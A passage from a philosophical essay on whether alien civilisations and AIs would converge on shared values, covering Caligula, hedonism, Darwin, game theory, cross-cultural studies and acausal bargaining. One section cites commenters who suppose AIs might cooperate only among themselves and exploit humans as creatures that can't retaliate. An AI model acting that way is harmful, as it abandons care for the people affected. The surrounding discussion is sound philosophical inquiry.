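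Smith also says his argument leaves the content and weight of the two shared desires very vague, so societies would need to agree on rules to make them precise. The paperclip and staple societies could both adopt the two desires and still fill their warehouses with different things. They would converge on one or two ends, which is much less than Cotton-Barratt's thesis requires.

### Is a perfectly consistent Caligula possible?

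Sharon Street defends the opposite view, that an agent's reasons depend on the values it happens to start with. She uses Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula who aims solely to maximise the suffering of others. He knows all the relevant facts, makes no mistakes in reasoning, and has desires that fit together perfectly. Street accepts that he has reason to torture people.

The historical emperor was probably nothing like this. Cruel people usually also want to be loved or admired, and they have friends whose pain upsets them, so their values contain inconsistencies that reflection could change. But Street's argument requires only that such a mind be possible, and it needn't be human. Like the brilliant sand-counter of the orthogonality thesis, one such mind would not refute the convergence thesis. It matters because, if nothing in reasoning itself counts against maximising suffering,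 reasoning itself is unlikely to steer other minds away from less horrible ends.

Kantians have answered in two ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Korsgaard argues that Caligula is inconsistent after all. He relies on his own humanity whenever he chooses a victim, so he is committed to valuing the victim's humanity, even if he never notices. This argument works only if valuing one's own humanity commits one to valuing everyone else's. Stephen Engstrom grants that Caligula involves no contradiction, but thinks that general facts about moral feeling and about how much people depend on one another rule him out. That may well be true of humans, but it wouldn't apply to a solitary creature that needed nobody.

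A rationalist could demand more than consistency. Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays seems irrational because he makes an arbitrary distinction between days. Perhaps a fully rational mind would give up every arbitrary distinction. This might remove many odd preferences, but it wouldn't remove Caligula's preference for making others suffer. If his exemption for himself seems arbitrary, he can welcome his own suffering too. "More suffering is better" is as simple and general as "less suffering is better", so a preference for simple principles gives no reason to choose a goal over its opposite.

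Street also defends the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Richard Chappell's blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) examines her version of him, called Indy. Every Tuesday, Indy's psychology changes so that he feels detached from pain, as a Buddhist monk might feel detached from the heat of burning coals. It then seems sensible for him to schedule painful operations for Tuesdays. Chappell replies that Indy only looks sensible because his Tuesday pain doesn't make him suffer. He imagines giving Indy a choice between suffering intensely on Tuesday, after a machine convinces him that it is Wednesday, and suffering moderately on the real Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit thought.

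Chappell's example shows that we can make an eccentric seem reasonable by quietly changing what he feels. It doesn't show that further reflection would change the mind of someone who really chose the Tuesday machine. But it does suggest that the choice seems mad mainly because of how the suffering would feel, rather than any inconsistency. The suffering would feel just as bad on Tuesday as on any other day, and worse than the alternative.

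### Can we feel that pain is bad?

The forum post *Contra hard moral anti-realism* responds to the claim that nobody can find values in reality by pointing out that people know directly whether they like what they are feeling. Its author offers to bet $2,000 against $1 that someone being waterboarded would want it to stop within three minutes. The author would probably win this bet with people of any culture, and perhaps with many animals and aliens too.

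*Should we expect moral convergence?* describes how such experiences could bring minds to the same values. Its author is attracted to the view that "once you experience certain states, you see that they're good". Someone who also wants to do the right thing will then conclude that it is right to produce more of those states. On this view, if future people care about morality and try a wide variety of experiences, they will reach the same view wherever they started.

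The philosopher Neil Sinhababu offers an argument that would support the first step. People disagree about fundamental moral questions, so many of them must be wrong. This suggests that the usual sources of moral belief, such as intuition, emotion and tradition, are unreliable. Introspection is more reliable, because people are generally good at telling what their present experiences are like. Sinhababu argues that you can tell that your experience of pleasure is good, just as you can tell that your experience of lemon yellow is bright. If introspection is the only reliable source of moral knowledge, then pleasure is the only thing we know to be good. An alien that felt pleasure would have the same evidence, whatever its upbringing or ancestry.

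I know by introspection that pleasure feels good, but it is less clear that I can also know this way that pleasure *is* good. Someone who notices himself enjoying a rival's humiliation may think his enjoyment makes matters worse, so people disagree about the value of pleasure too. If disagreement discredits moral intuition, it should also make us doubt that pleasure is good. Sinhababu can reply that this person is relying on his intuitions about cruelty and not attending to the pleasure itself. That may be so, but Sinhababu then needs a way to separate introspection from intuition without assuming that the hedonist's reports are the accurate ones. Smith had a similar problem in saying which philosophers were ideal reasoners.

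*Contra hard moral anti-realism* offers another reason to favour pleasure over its rivals. It suggests that if you value something other than experience for its own sake, then probably either an unfeeling process shaped your values or the thing is really a means to better experiences. But natural selection is an unfeeling process, and it shaped our pleasures as well. A hedonist can answer that selection determined only which things cause pleasure. A vulture and a human enjoy very different meals, but may still feel the same sort of enjoyment. This is a good reply, and it shows why hedonism is a natural theory for someone who expects convergence, because species can keep their different tastes and still agree about what makes satisfying them worthwhile. But the reply doesn't show that knowledge or friendship has no value apart from how it feels.

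### Minds that don't feel, and minds that don't mind

This argument doesn't apply to minds that feel nothing, if such minds exist. Such a mind might predict exactly when humans scream, and which drugs make them stop, without knowing what pain is like. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering throughout the living world, would call this a serious kind of ignorance. He regards the scale from agony to bliss as a measure of value built into the world, so in his view a mind that has never felt anything has missed one of the world's most important features. But unlike a mind that miscounts, an unfeeling mind might never be worse off for its ignorance. Even if it learned that it was missing something, it would need some reason to want to find out what.

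A mind might also feel pain without being bothered by it. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows brain damage, report that they are in pain yet seem untroubled by it. Such cases raise the question of what "pain" means. If a feeling counts as pain only when a creature wants it to stop, then every creature in pain wants its pain to stop, but only by definition, and we still wouldn't know which aliens have such feelings. If pain is instead a sensation that a creature can have without disliking it, then feeling pain doesn't guarantee disvaluing it.

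The hedonist's best reply is probably that suffering, the unpleasant part of pain, is what matters, and that people with asymbolia have the sensation without the suffering. On this view, everyone who suffers does have something in their experience that pushes them away from it. How many kinds of mind suffer in this sense is an empirical question that introspection can't answer.

A mind that knows what pleasure is like might still not make it an ultimate goal. Forethought distinguishes between wanting to do some particular good thing and wanting to do whatever is best. Alice may want to help the poor because she cares about them, and believe that this is best, but be unwilling to change course if she learns that something else is better. Knowing what pleasure is like seems to lead minds to the same values only if they want to do whatever is best. In Forethought's example, you might suspect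 that years of ethical reflection would leave you unable to justify spending more on your partner's birthday present than on a stranger's needs, but buy the present anyway and not feel that you had made a mistake.

### From my pain to anyone's

Even if every feeling creature wants its own suffering to stop, their aims can conflict. If two of them are in agony and there is only one dose of painkiller, each will want it for itself. To reach a shared ultimate value, they would have to go from "my suffering is bad for me" to "suffering is bad, whoever has it".

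Pearce thinks ignorance explains why people don't take this step. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else touched. A mind that understood everyone's experiences as vividly as its own, he argues, would no more ignore your agony than leave its own hand in a fire. But if I feel your pain as my own, I can often get rid of it by looking away, so I would have a reason to help you only when helping was easier than looking away. Pearce could say that someone who looks away hasn't fully understood, but he would then be counting concern for others as part of understanding them. Caligula may also need to understand very well what pain is like to cause as much of it as he can.

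A better argument may be that whose pain it is matters no more than whether it comes on a Tuesday. When I attend to a pain, I notice that it throbs and that I want it to end, but nothing in the feeling explains why it should matter more because it is mine. If it is bad because of how it feels, then an identical feeling in you is just as bad. I find this persuasive only if the badness belongs to the pain itself. An egoist can say he has learned from his pain that it is bad *for him*, and that he expects yours to be bad for you. He can also say that whose pain it is makes a real difference to him, unlike the day of the week, because he feels only his own.

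In more recent work, from 2016, Street explores a different answer to the egoist. She suggests that ethics might be objective if every agent faces the same problem and ethics is the best solution to it. The problem, she thinks, is that everyone is attached to things they will lose. Drawing on Buddhist thought, she proposes that we identify with awareness itself, a point of view that isn't tied to any one person and so has nothing to lose. Someone who did this would have no special reason to put their own suffering first. Her proposal depends on every agent minding loss and on there being no better remedy. A creature that formed no lasting attachments wouldn't have the problem, and one that did form them might prefer to protect what it loves.

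### Which experiences are best?

Civilisations that all cared about everyone's experiences might still disagree about which experiences to create. John Stuart Mill proposed settling such questions by asking people who have tried both alternatives. This works tolerably well for comparing poetry with drinking games, but less well for two species with different senses and emotions. To have the other's experiences, members of either species would have to change their brains so much that their old preferences might not survive.

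*Should we expect moral convergence?* raises the concern that people who weren't adventurous enough could miss almost all the available value. Perhaps some unusual state of matter supports experiences 100 times better than any others. A civilisation that never tried it could be quite content, and would have no way of feeling what it was missing.

A mind that cares about pleasure and pain also has to weigh them against each other. Imagine two civilisations that have felt both and think that nothing else matters. They consider a world with 100 units of pleasure and 10 units of pain, measured by intensity and duration. The first civilisation counts a unit of each equally, so it values the world at 100 − 10 = 90 and wants to create many more like it. The second thinks a unit of pain is 20 times as bad as a unit of pleasure is good, so it values the world at 100 − 200 = −100 and wants to prevent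 any more. Experience would settle their disagreement only if it also showed how much pleasure makes up for a given pain.

### Which minds could these arguments reach?

The arguments from reason apply only to creatures that can question their own desires. Smith counts kangaroos, magpies and great white sharks as agents, since they have desires and act on them, but he doesn't think they have reasons in the sense that matters for morality, because they can't think that they would be open to criticism for acting otherwise. Any species capable of science could presumably have such thoughts, so if Korsgaard's argument worked, it would apply to nearly every civilisation, including one whose members felt nothing.

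The argument from experience starts with a different group, minds that can feel. A shark that can suffer already has a reason, in the hedonist's sense, to avoid suffering, but it will never conclude that the suffering of seals is bad. To reach the hedonist's values, a mind has to feel, think about what it feels, and extend its conclusion to others. This excludes most animals on Earth as well as any civilisation that cannot feel.

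The two arguments also support different values. A civilisation that valued only rational agency might carefully avoid coercing other reasoning beings but ignore the pain of animals that can't reason. A civilisation that valued only good experiences might want to replace reasoning beings with simpler, happier ones, whether or not those being replaced agreed. Creatures like us, who both reason and suffer, might find both arguments persuasive and still have to decide how much weight to give each.

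## Would other social species arrive at our values?

Species that evolved to live in groups might come to share values even if no moral argument could persuade them, because group life may pose similar problems everywhere. In *The Descent of Man*, Charles Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once it became about as intelligent as a human, but he didn't expect every such animal to have the same conscience.

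Darwin's explanation starts with the fact that some desires last longer than others. A hungry animal that snatches food from a companion soon stops being hungry and can hardly remember the hunger, but its attachment to its companions lasts. If it can think about the past, it will notice that it acted on a brief desire instead of a lasting one, and feel that it ought to have acted differently. Once the species has language, the community can also tell its members what it expects of them.

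The acts the animal regrets depend on its instincts. Darwin wrote that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a "superior bee" would surely want a milder way to limit the population. Darwin doubted it, since many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls. But Darwin was describing what people had done, and Sidgwick may have meant a bee that had thought harder. They could both be right if the first bees with a conscience felt a duty to kill their brothers, but later generations stopped after reflecting on it.

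### Are values more like eyes?

People who expect convergence often compare values to wings or eyes. Birds, bats and insects evolved wings separately, and octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes that work like cameras. The forum post *Alien Axiology* says eyes evolved independently over 100 times, and argues that limited resources, psychology and game theory similarly push all intelligent species towards one framework of values.

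Eyes are alike because light behaves the same way everywhere and there are only a few good ways to focus it. Social species would converge on similar values in the same way only if just a few sets of values allowed a species to live in groups.

However, evolution has also produced bee-like societies many times, in insects and even in mammals. In *Meeting Aliens*, a University of Edinburgh lecture summary, the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris predicts that alien life will almost certainly include eusocial species, in which most members help to raise the young of a few breeders. He thinks intelligence is just as inevitable. If he is right about both, some species might be intelligent and eusocial, and Darwin's bees would be a realistic example of an alien civilisation. So convergent evolution could produce several common types of morality rather than one.

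### Why cooperation can pay

The problem of cooperation is the best candidate for something that shapes values as optics shapes eyes. Game theorists study it with the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the choice Pinker's two neighbours faced between sharing and hoarding food. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does.

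The result can change if the players may meet again. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *w* of another, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. A player who is deciding whether to cheat can compare two expected totals:

- Always cooperating gives 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*).
- Defecting now gives 5, and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

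Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, or when *w* is at least one half. When *w* is one half, both totals are 6. When *w* is 0.9, cooperation gives 30 and defection gives 14. When *w* is 0.2, cooperation gives 3.75 and defection gives 5.25.

This calculation doesn't depend on human nature, so it applies to any species whose members face similar payoffs. Such a species has reason to value returning favours and punishing cheats. It also has reason to value honesty, because its members need to know who has cheated. If punishment is permanent, one misunderstanding can end cooperation for good, so a species whose members make mistakes may come to value apology and forgiveness too.

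But cooperation is not inevitable even when *w* is high. If both players always defect, neither gains by being the first to cooperate, since that player would get 0 instead of 1. Two similar species could therefore settle into different habits. Even if both evolved to value honesty for its own sake, they could still disagree about what to do with the gains from cooperation.

### Creatures that can't retaliate

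Now suppose that one player can neither retaliate nor leave, and always cooperates. The other player gets 5 points per round by exploiting them and 3 by cooperating. If *w* is 0.9, exploitation gives a total of 50 points and cooperation 30. A longer relationship now increases the gain from exploitation. Farm animals are roughly in this position. Outsiders may be able to retaliate, but if two groups rarely meet, *w* may be too low to make cooperation worthwhile.

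Animals sometimes help others that can't repay them. Darwin describes a blind pelican in Utah so fat that its companions must have been feeding it for a long time. He also describes herds that drive out a wounded member or gore it to death. Hale explains in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics* that Darwin traced real concern for others to selection between groups and to the feelings between parents and their young. Parents who neglect their babies leave fewer descendants, even though the babies can't punish them.

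A species with a long childhood might have tender feelings that it could extend to other helpless creatures, while one that lays thousands of eggs and swims away might not. Darwin thought that even animals that feel sympathy feel it only for members of their own community.

Human concern for outsiders seems to vary with circumstances. Enke's *Market exposure and human morality* examines the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Trust, helpfulness and moral values that apply to everyone were more prominent in the folklore of societies that used money and traded with other communities. Enke offers tentative evidence that trade caused part of this difference, perhaps because it turned strangers into people one expected to meet again. This suggests that a species with little reason to trade might never develop much concern for strangers.

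### What 60 societies approve of

In *Is It Good to Cooperate*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested whether human societies approve of the behaviour that game theory predicts. They identified seven kinds of cooperation and predicted that people everywhere would consider all seven morally good.

They used an archive of anthropologists' reports on 60 societies in six regions of the world, chosen to limit the effect of neighbouring societies copying one another. For each society, at least one trained observer had lived there for over a year and had a working knowledge of the language. The search produced 3,460 paragraphs. Two of the researchers coded them all, and a third person who didn't know the hypothesis coded the 1,426 that seemed relevant. The three then resolved their disagreements through discussion.

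They found 962 cases in which a paragraph showed moral approval or disapproval of one of the seven behaviours, and 961 showed approval. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia, who were said to admire open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk showed approval of respecting property.

| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval | Share of the 60 |
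|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | 90% |
| Helping kin | 47 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 73% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 58% |
| Being brave | 32 | 53% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | 15% |

The coders counted dividing resources only when it settled or prevented a dispute, and left out general praise for sharing, so the low figure doesn't mean that 51 societies rejected fairness. But they also counted a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, which probably increased the number of favourable cases. Still, the study is good evidence that humans widely approve of these kinds of cooperation.

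The study by Curry and colleagues is much weaker evidence that humans share a morality, because the coders recorded only whether a society approved of each behaviour, not how much weight the society gave it. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before group and others did the reverse. David Wong, a philosopher who commented on the paper, gives an example from a single tradition. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, but the later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father.

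Darwin's bees could also approve of all seven behaviours. They might think it usually good to help a brother and still kill him when the hive required it. Curry and colleagues' theory allows for this, since it predicts that people will condemn a form of cooperation when it gets in the way of a larger one.

The psychologist Paul Bloom objected that morality covers more than cooperation, including sex and the treatment of the dead. Curry and colleagues replied that much of sexual morality may turn out to serve cooperation. Bloom also mentioned utilitarian friends who think family ties have no special moral weight. Curry and colleagues treat such people as outliers, which is reasonable in a survey of what humans generally believe. But the convergence thesis is about what people would value after long reflection, and philosophers with unusual views may have reflected more than most people.

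### Has human morality outgrown its origins?

Cotton-Barratt thinks that human morality has already moved beyond its original reproductive purpose. He also thinks that people can make moral progress by reflecting, in the sense that they reach conclusions their former selves would have found persuasive. When intelligent people have thought about a question for a long time, he would sooner move towards their views than expect them to move towards his. If he had to give someone control of the universe, he would care less about their current moral views than about whether they would work hard to find out what is right.

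He has these intuitions more strongly about ethics than about taste, but less strongly when he thinks about people from distant cultures. We would expect this pattern if reflection leads people to agree, but also if thoughtful people from similar cultures just influence one another.

If he is right that humans have outgrown the original purpose of their morality, Cotton-Barratt sees three possible outcomes, to which he gives rough probabilities:

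1. **No convergence even among humans (40%).** Reflection brings people closer for a while, but their values eventually separate.
2. **Convergence among humans only (15%).** Many humans reach the same values, but these depend on peculiarities of our species.
3. **Wider convergence (45%).** Human values approach something that some alien minds would also reach, perhaps mainly those that evolved in social groups.

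The 75% that he gives to the convergence thesis as a whole is higher partly because it includes agreement reached by bargaining.

It seems least likely to him that only humans would converge, because this hypothesis is more complicated. The other outcomes could follow from one pattern that holds for all minds, whereas this one requires human minds to be much closer to each other than to other minds.

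But human minds probably are especially similar to each other, since humans share nearly all their genes. Suppose two humans' values start 1 unit apart, a human's and an alien's start 100 units apart, and values within 10 units of each other count as approximately the same. Suppose also that reflection multiplies every distance by the same number. If that number is 0.01, everyone ends up agreeing. If it is 20, not even the humans agree. If it is between 0.1 and 10, the humans agree with each other but not with the alien. So reflection could affect all minds in the same way and still produce any of these three outcomes.

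Cotton-Barratt could reply that the effects of reflection compound over time. If distances grow by 10% each century, two humans who start 1 unit apart will be almost 14,000 units apart after 100 centuries. If distances shrink by 10% each century, the human and the alien will be only about 0.003 units apart. For humans to converge with each other but not with aliens, distances would have to stay almost constant for a very long time, which seems unlikely.

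This reply assumes that reflection affects every pair of minds in the same way. Whether two minds reach the same values may instead depend on where they start, much as raindrops that land close together on a mountain range usually flow into the same river, while those on opposite sides of the ridge flow to different seas. Humans might all start on one side of the ridge and intelligent bees on the other. That hypothesis is also simple, so 15% seems too low.

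### Would competing machines develop similar values?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) thinks many animals have drives like ours, including affection, curiosity and anger at cheats, and that a society of AIs might develop something similar. Competition can favour kindness, because groups that cooperate can beat individuals who fight each other. Some people fear that competition among many AIs would eliminate everything we value and leave only agents that seek power and copy themselves, but Millidge points out that fierce competition also produced humans.

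One commenter replied that evolution could have solved the same problems in other ways, producing tool-using omnivores whose social instincts were as different from ours "as a crab leg is from a mouse leg".

Millidge doesn't expect competition to produce recognisable values in all circumstances. He lists six conditions:

- Agents have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them.
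- They can gain by working together.
- Cheating is possible, so they need ways to prevent it.
- They remember one another and have reputations.
- They can communicate well.
- They have limited computing power.

The last condition matters because rules such as "do not steal" save agents from working out each time whether they would get away with stealing. An AI that could always do that calculation might cooperate reliably without having anything that a moral philosopher would call values. AIs might fail to meet other conditions too. One might become stronger than all the rest combined, or they might read each other's minds so well that nobody could cheat. Two AIs that each cared about only one thing, such as paperclips or staplers, might have little to trade.

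Another commenter thought that agents wouldn't need enormous computing power to abandon such rules, because people drop rules of thumb all the time. As a child, the commenter learned to ask their parents for lifts, and stopped almost as soon as this was no longer useful. An agent that cooperates only because cooperation has been useful to it may likewise betray its allies when circumstances change, whereas a real friend cares about them for their own sake.

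Cooperative machines might also care only about each other, which would put humans in the position of the creatures that can't retaliate. A commenter compared such machines to corporations, which have reputations and make agreements, although "a world of corps only would be a dead one". The commenter saw no good reason to be confident that the machines' affection would extend to humans, or even to machines capable of experience. A reply in the same discussion accepted that cooperation among AIs "doesn't have to involve humans" and needn't lead to values we would think good.

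### Did evolution lead us to moral truth?

If evolution gave us many of our values because they are true, as a moral realist might hope, other species might have evolved towards the same truths. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that realists have no good account of how evolution and moral truth are related.

Street begins with how natural selection has influenced what people value. Nearly everyone thinks they should protect their children and return favours, and creatures that thought the opposite would have left few descendants. If we had evolved more like lions, males would often have felt that they should kill offspring that weren't their own, and the mothers wouldn't have resented it. Street accepts that culture and reflection also shape our moral judgements, but thinks those judgements would have been very different if we had started with a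 lion's instincts.

Suppose first that natural selection shaped our values but was unrelated to moral truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. You would get there only by luck. A realist may answer that reflection lets us correct our values. Street replies that we can test our values only against other values we hold, which selection also shaped.

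Street thinks there is a simpler explanation for our values than that selection favoured them because they were true. Ancestors who believed that they should care for their children did care for them, and so left more descendants, whether or not the belief was true. This also explains why people tend to favour their own group over outsiders. The realist can't say that this tendency evolved because outsiders really matter less, since many people now reject that idea on reflection.

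Realists have defended both sides of Street's dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can defend one side of the dilemma if a particular claim about value is true and the other side if it is false. He concludes that the dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had about moral knowledge.

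Even if Street is right, similar evolutionary pressures could give social species similar values, whether or not those values are true. Her point about reflection is a bigger problem for the convergence thesis. If each species can test its values only against its other values, intelligent lions and intelligent bees might reflect equally well and still have very different values.

But the example of outsiders shows that reflection can overturn a tendency that evolution gave us. People may have rejected that tendency by relying on other ones, such as sympathy and a dislike of arbitrary distinctions. Whether other species would do the same depends on how many of those other tendencies they share and how much weight they give them.

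If lions, bees and humans all condemned theft within their own groups, the benefits of cooperation could explain why. But those benefits could not explain why all three would care for creatures that could never help or harm them.

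## Could bargaining between distant civilisations give them common values?

Two civilisations too far apart to exchange signals can't reward or punish each other, but some decision theorists think they could still cooperate if they reason in similar ways. This is called acausal cooperation because neither side causes the other to do anything. If it works, civilisations that disagree about what matters might still come to pursue a common aim.

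### Cooperating without contact

Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) explains the idea with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who can't communicate each receive a letter asking them to reply with C or D. Each C gives every other player $2, and each D gives its sender $5. The players care only about their own money. Each player gets 19 × $2 = $38 if everyone sends C and $5 if everyone sends D. But whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by sending D, so under standard game theory, each of them should send D.

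Now suppose the players are exact copies of one another in identical rooms. They will all choose the same letter, so each gets $38 if they send C and $5 if they don't, and C looks better. If you send C, you can infer that the other copies will too, even though your choice doesn't cause theirs. The players needn't be exact copies for this to work. If sending C raises the probability that each other player sends C by *p*, you give up $5 and can expect 19 × $2 × *p* more from the others. Sending C is therefore worthwhile when *p* is above about 13%.

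Causal decision theorists, who judge an act only by what it brings about, still recommend D. They can point to cases where treating your own choice as evidence seems foolish. If a gene made people chew gum and also gave them throat abscesses, while the gum itself offered some protection, it would be a mistake to refuse gum because chewers get more abscesses. Refusing doesn't change your genes. Oesterheld replies that the copies are linked differently, because the same reasoning produces all their choices. If it leads one copy to send C, it leads the others to send it too. Several decision theories recommend both chewing the gum and sending C. Decision theorists have not settled the dispute, and the case for acausal cooperation depends on the outcome.

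To apply the idea to civilisations, we can imagine the paperclip and staple societies in galaxies too far apart for them ever to interact. The first wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, wherever they are, and the second wants the same for staples. Because of the materials nearby, the paperclip society can make either 10 paperclips or 30 staples, and the staple society can make either 10 staples or 30 paperclips.

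| | Staple society makes staples | Staple society makes paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip society makes paperclips** | 10 paperclips, 10 staples | 40 paperclips, no staples |
| **Paperclip society makes staples** | No paperclips, 40 staples | 30 paperclips, 30 staples |

If each society is sure that the other will choose as it does, each makes the other's product, and both get 30 of what they want instead of 10. If the paperclip society thinks there is only an 80% chance that the other will choose the same way, it can expect 0.8 × 30 = 24 paperclips from making staples and 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16 from making paperclips, so it should still make staples. At 60%, it can expect 18 from making staples and 22 from making paperclips, so it should make paperclips.

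The paperclip society's terminal values haven't changed, although an astronomer who saw only its factories would think it loved staples. If it discovered that the staple society reasoned quite differently, or didn't exist, it would go straight back to making paperclips.

### A compromise across the universe

Oesterheld thinks we are in this position because the universe, or a multiverse, probably contains an enormous number of civilisations. Even a weak link between our choices and theirs could then matter. Suppose 99.99% of them ignore the argument, but a billion others each become 1% more likely to cooperate if we do. If we cooperate, we should then expect 10 million more of them to cooperate. Some might do the opposite of whatever we do, but they can't all be one another's opposites. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A does the same as C.

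The civilisations have to reason similarly enough for their choices to be correlated, yet differ enough in their values to have something to trade. Oesterheld argues that agents with different values can reason alike, because a decision theory tells an agent how to pursue its goals, whatever they are. He is responding to the worry that only near-copies of us reason as we do, and that near-copies would share our values anyway. He imagines Hofstadter's game played by 20 sadists who win hours of torturing someone instead of dollars. The reasoning that leads the original players to cooperate would lead the sadists to cooperate too, which would result in more torture. He also notes that Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik agree about the relevant parts of decision theory but have very different values. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of later work, which calls the idea evidential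 cooperation in large worlds, includes research on whether our choices are analogous to those of AIs.

So Oesterheld's proposal is for civilisations whose values have *not* converged. If they had, he points out, cooperation would be mostly unnecessary.

Participants don't need to help the particular civilisations that help them. We might help one that can't help us, and be helped by another that we can't help. Oesterheld argues that everyone should therefore maximise the same weighted sum of all the participants' utility functions. This follows from a version of a theorem by John Harsanyi, given a modest condition on the compromise. If every participant likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise must rank it at least as high. Any compromise that meets this condition is equivalent to a weighted sum.

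The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. If a paperclip and a staple count equally, each society should make the other's product, because 30 is more than 10. But if a paperclip counts as much as four staples, the paperclip society should make paperclips, since 4 × 10 is more than 30, and so should the staple society, since 4 × 30 is more than 10. The result is 40 paperclips and no staples, so the staple society would have done better on its own.

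Oesterheld suggests choosing weights that give every participant the same expected gain, perhaps in proportion to the resources it contributes, because otherwise some would have no reason to join. If a millionaire and a beggar agreed to give equal weight to each other's wishes, the millionaire would spend half her fortune and get little back. But weights that keep the millionaire in the bargain make the result depend on the participants' power as well as their values. The participants also have to arrive at the same weights without discussing them.

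### Which values would the bargain contain?

A civilisation can take part in this bargaining only if it cares about what happens far away. One that cares only about its own planet, or its own state of mind, gains nothing from what distant strangers do. The others must also be able to work out roughly what it wants.

Oesterheld proposes finding out what distant civilisations value by studying what humans want for distant people and places, or by working out which values biological and cultural evolution tend to produce. In research by Bain, Hornsey and colleagues that he cites, people imagined how changes such as legalising marijuana would affect society in 2050. The most reliable predictor of whether they supported a change was whether they thought it would make people more caring and moral, while their expectations about wealth, technology and crime mattered less. Oesterheld takes this as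 a hint that many participants in the bargaining may care about the character of distant people as well as their happiness. But he warns that most participants might be artificial minds or creatures very unlike us.

The bargain combines the values that civilisations bring to it, so its content depends on which values are already widespread. If nine participants in ten want less suffering, the tenth wants more, and all are equally powerful and care equally strongly, the compromise will oppose suffering. If the proportions were reversed, bargaining would instead give them a shared aim that favours suffering.

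### The answer that everyone expects

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2023 that people focus too much on trades with particular imagined aliens. In the usual scenario, humans simulate aliens who are simulating humans, and so on forever. Critch pointed out that each side could instead reason about the other, which would take much less computation. He also thought that a civilisation would do better to produce what distant civilisations value in general than to make separate deals. He suggested that civilisations could also settle on norms, and refuse to trade some things at all. He thought moral philosophers had already been doing something like this by asking what everyone who reflects on norms would support.

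Critch's main candidates were norms about respecting boundaries, such as skin, fences and national borders. A rule that visitors need consent before entering a home seems more likely to be widespread in the universe than a rule about following this season's fashions. He didn't try to say whether civilisations would hold such norms as means or as ends, but he expected some to do each.

Critch's *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) develops the idea with a puzzle in the style of Thomas Schelling. You have to meet someone in Paris during the day tomorrow, but you can't contact each other. Critch expects most people to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon. If ten strangers join the game, all trying to pick the most popular place, you should become more confident in the obvious choice. The others become more confident too, so more of them think it's worth walking there, which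 gives you still more reason to go.

Critch then replaces the meeting place with a moral verdict. In this thought experiment, members of every plausible kind of civilisation are each asked separately whether stealing is good or bad. They must pick one, and they all know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. If the most common answer is "bad", Critch calls stealing cosmically Schelling-bad. "Bad" here means only that the stealing counts against an action, other things being equal.

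Critch defines stealing, roughly, as taking resources from an agent that is capable of cooperation, without its permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. Any civilisation that makes plans needs some of those expectations to hold, so it is easy to see how a norm against stealing helps it survive and grow. It is hard to imagine a successful civilisation that openly teaches that stealing is good, because everyone in it would have to devote so much effort to guarding things. Critch thinks reflective minds anywhere would notice that the case against stealing is simple, while the case for it is contrived. Since each mind is trying to give the same answer as the rest, even a small difference between the cases is enough to make "bad" the obvious answer. He argues similarly that mutually beneficial trade is Schelling-good.

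The simple answer isn't always the right one. In one of Critch's examples, 10% of the population answers "good" for a simple reason, 20% answers "bad" for a simple reason, and 70% answers "good" for a reason that is hard to understand. Someone who can follow only the simple reasons might wrongly guess that most of the population would settle on "bad".

Even complete agreement of this kind would be very different from shared values. Someone can go to the Eiffel Tower to meet a friend without liking the tower. Critch distinguishes recognising a norm from endorsing it and from following it. He has known communities where most people had sex before marriage, yet everyone would have predicted the answer "bad" if asked about it. In Oesterheld's scheme, civilisations at least act on the compromise, whereas Critch's argument could succeed even if hardly anyone acted on the answer.

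### Would every civilisation ask about stealing?

One reader of Critch's essay objected that a civilisation happy to rob outsiders would find his question unnatural. It would ask separately about stealing from insiders and from outsiders, and would expect the answers "bad" and "good" respectively. Critch replied that groups belong to larger groups, which also gain from trade and suffer from internal conflict, so theft between nations or planets is the same as theft within a group, on a larger scale. He allowed that stealing from outsiders might be less bad than stealing from insiders, and that some human groups do expect the answers the reader described.

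Critch's reply is strongest when the groups will eventually have to live together. The reader pointed out that enforcing laws is harder at larger scales, which makes conflict between nations harder to escape than conflict between neighbours. If two civilisations can never interact, they don't form a larger society that could flourish or fail.

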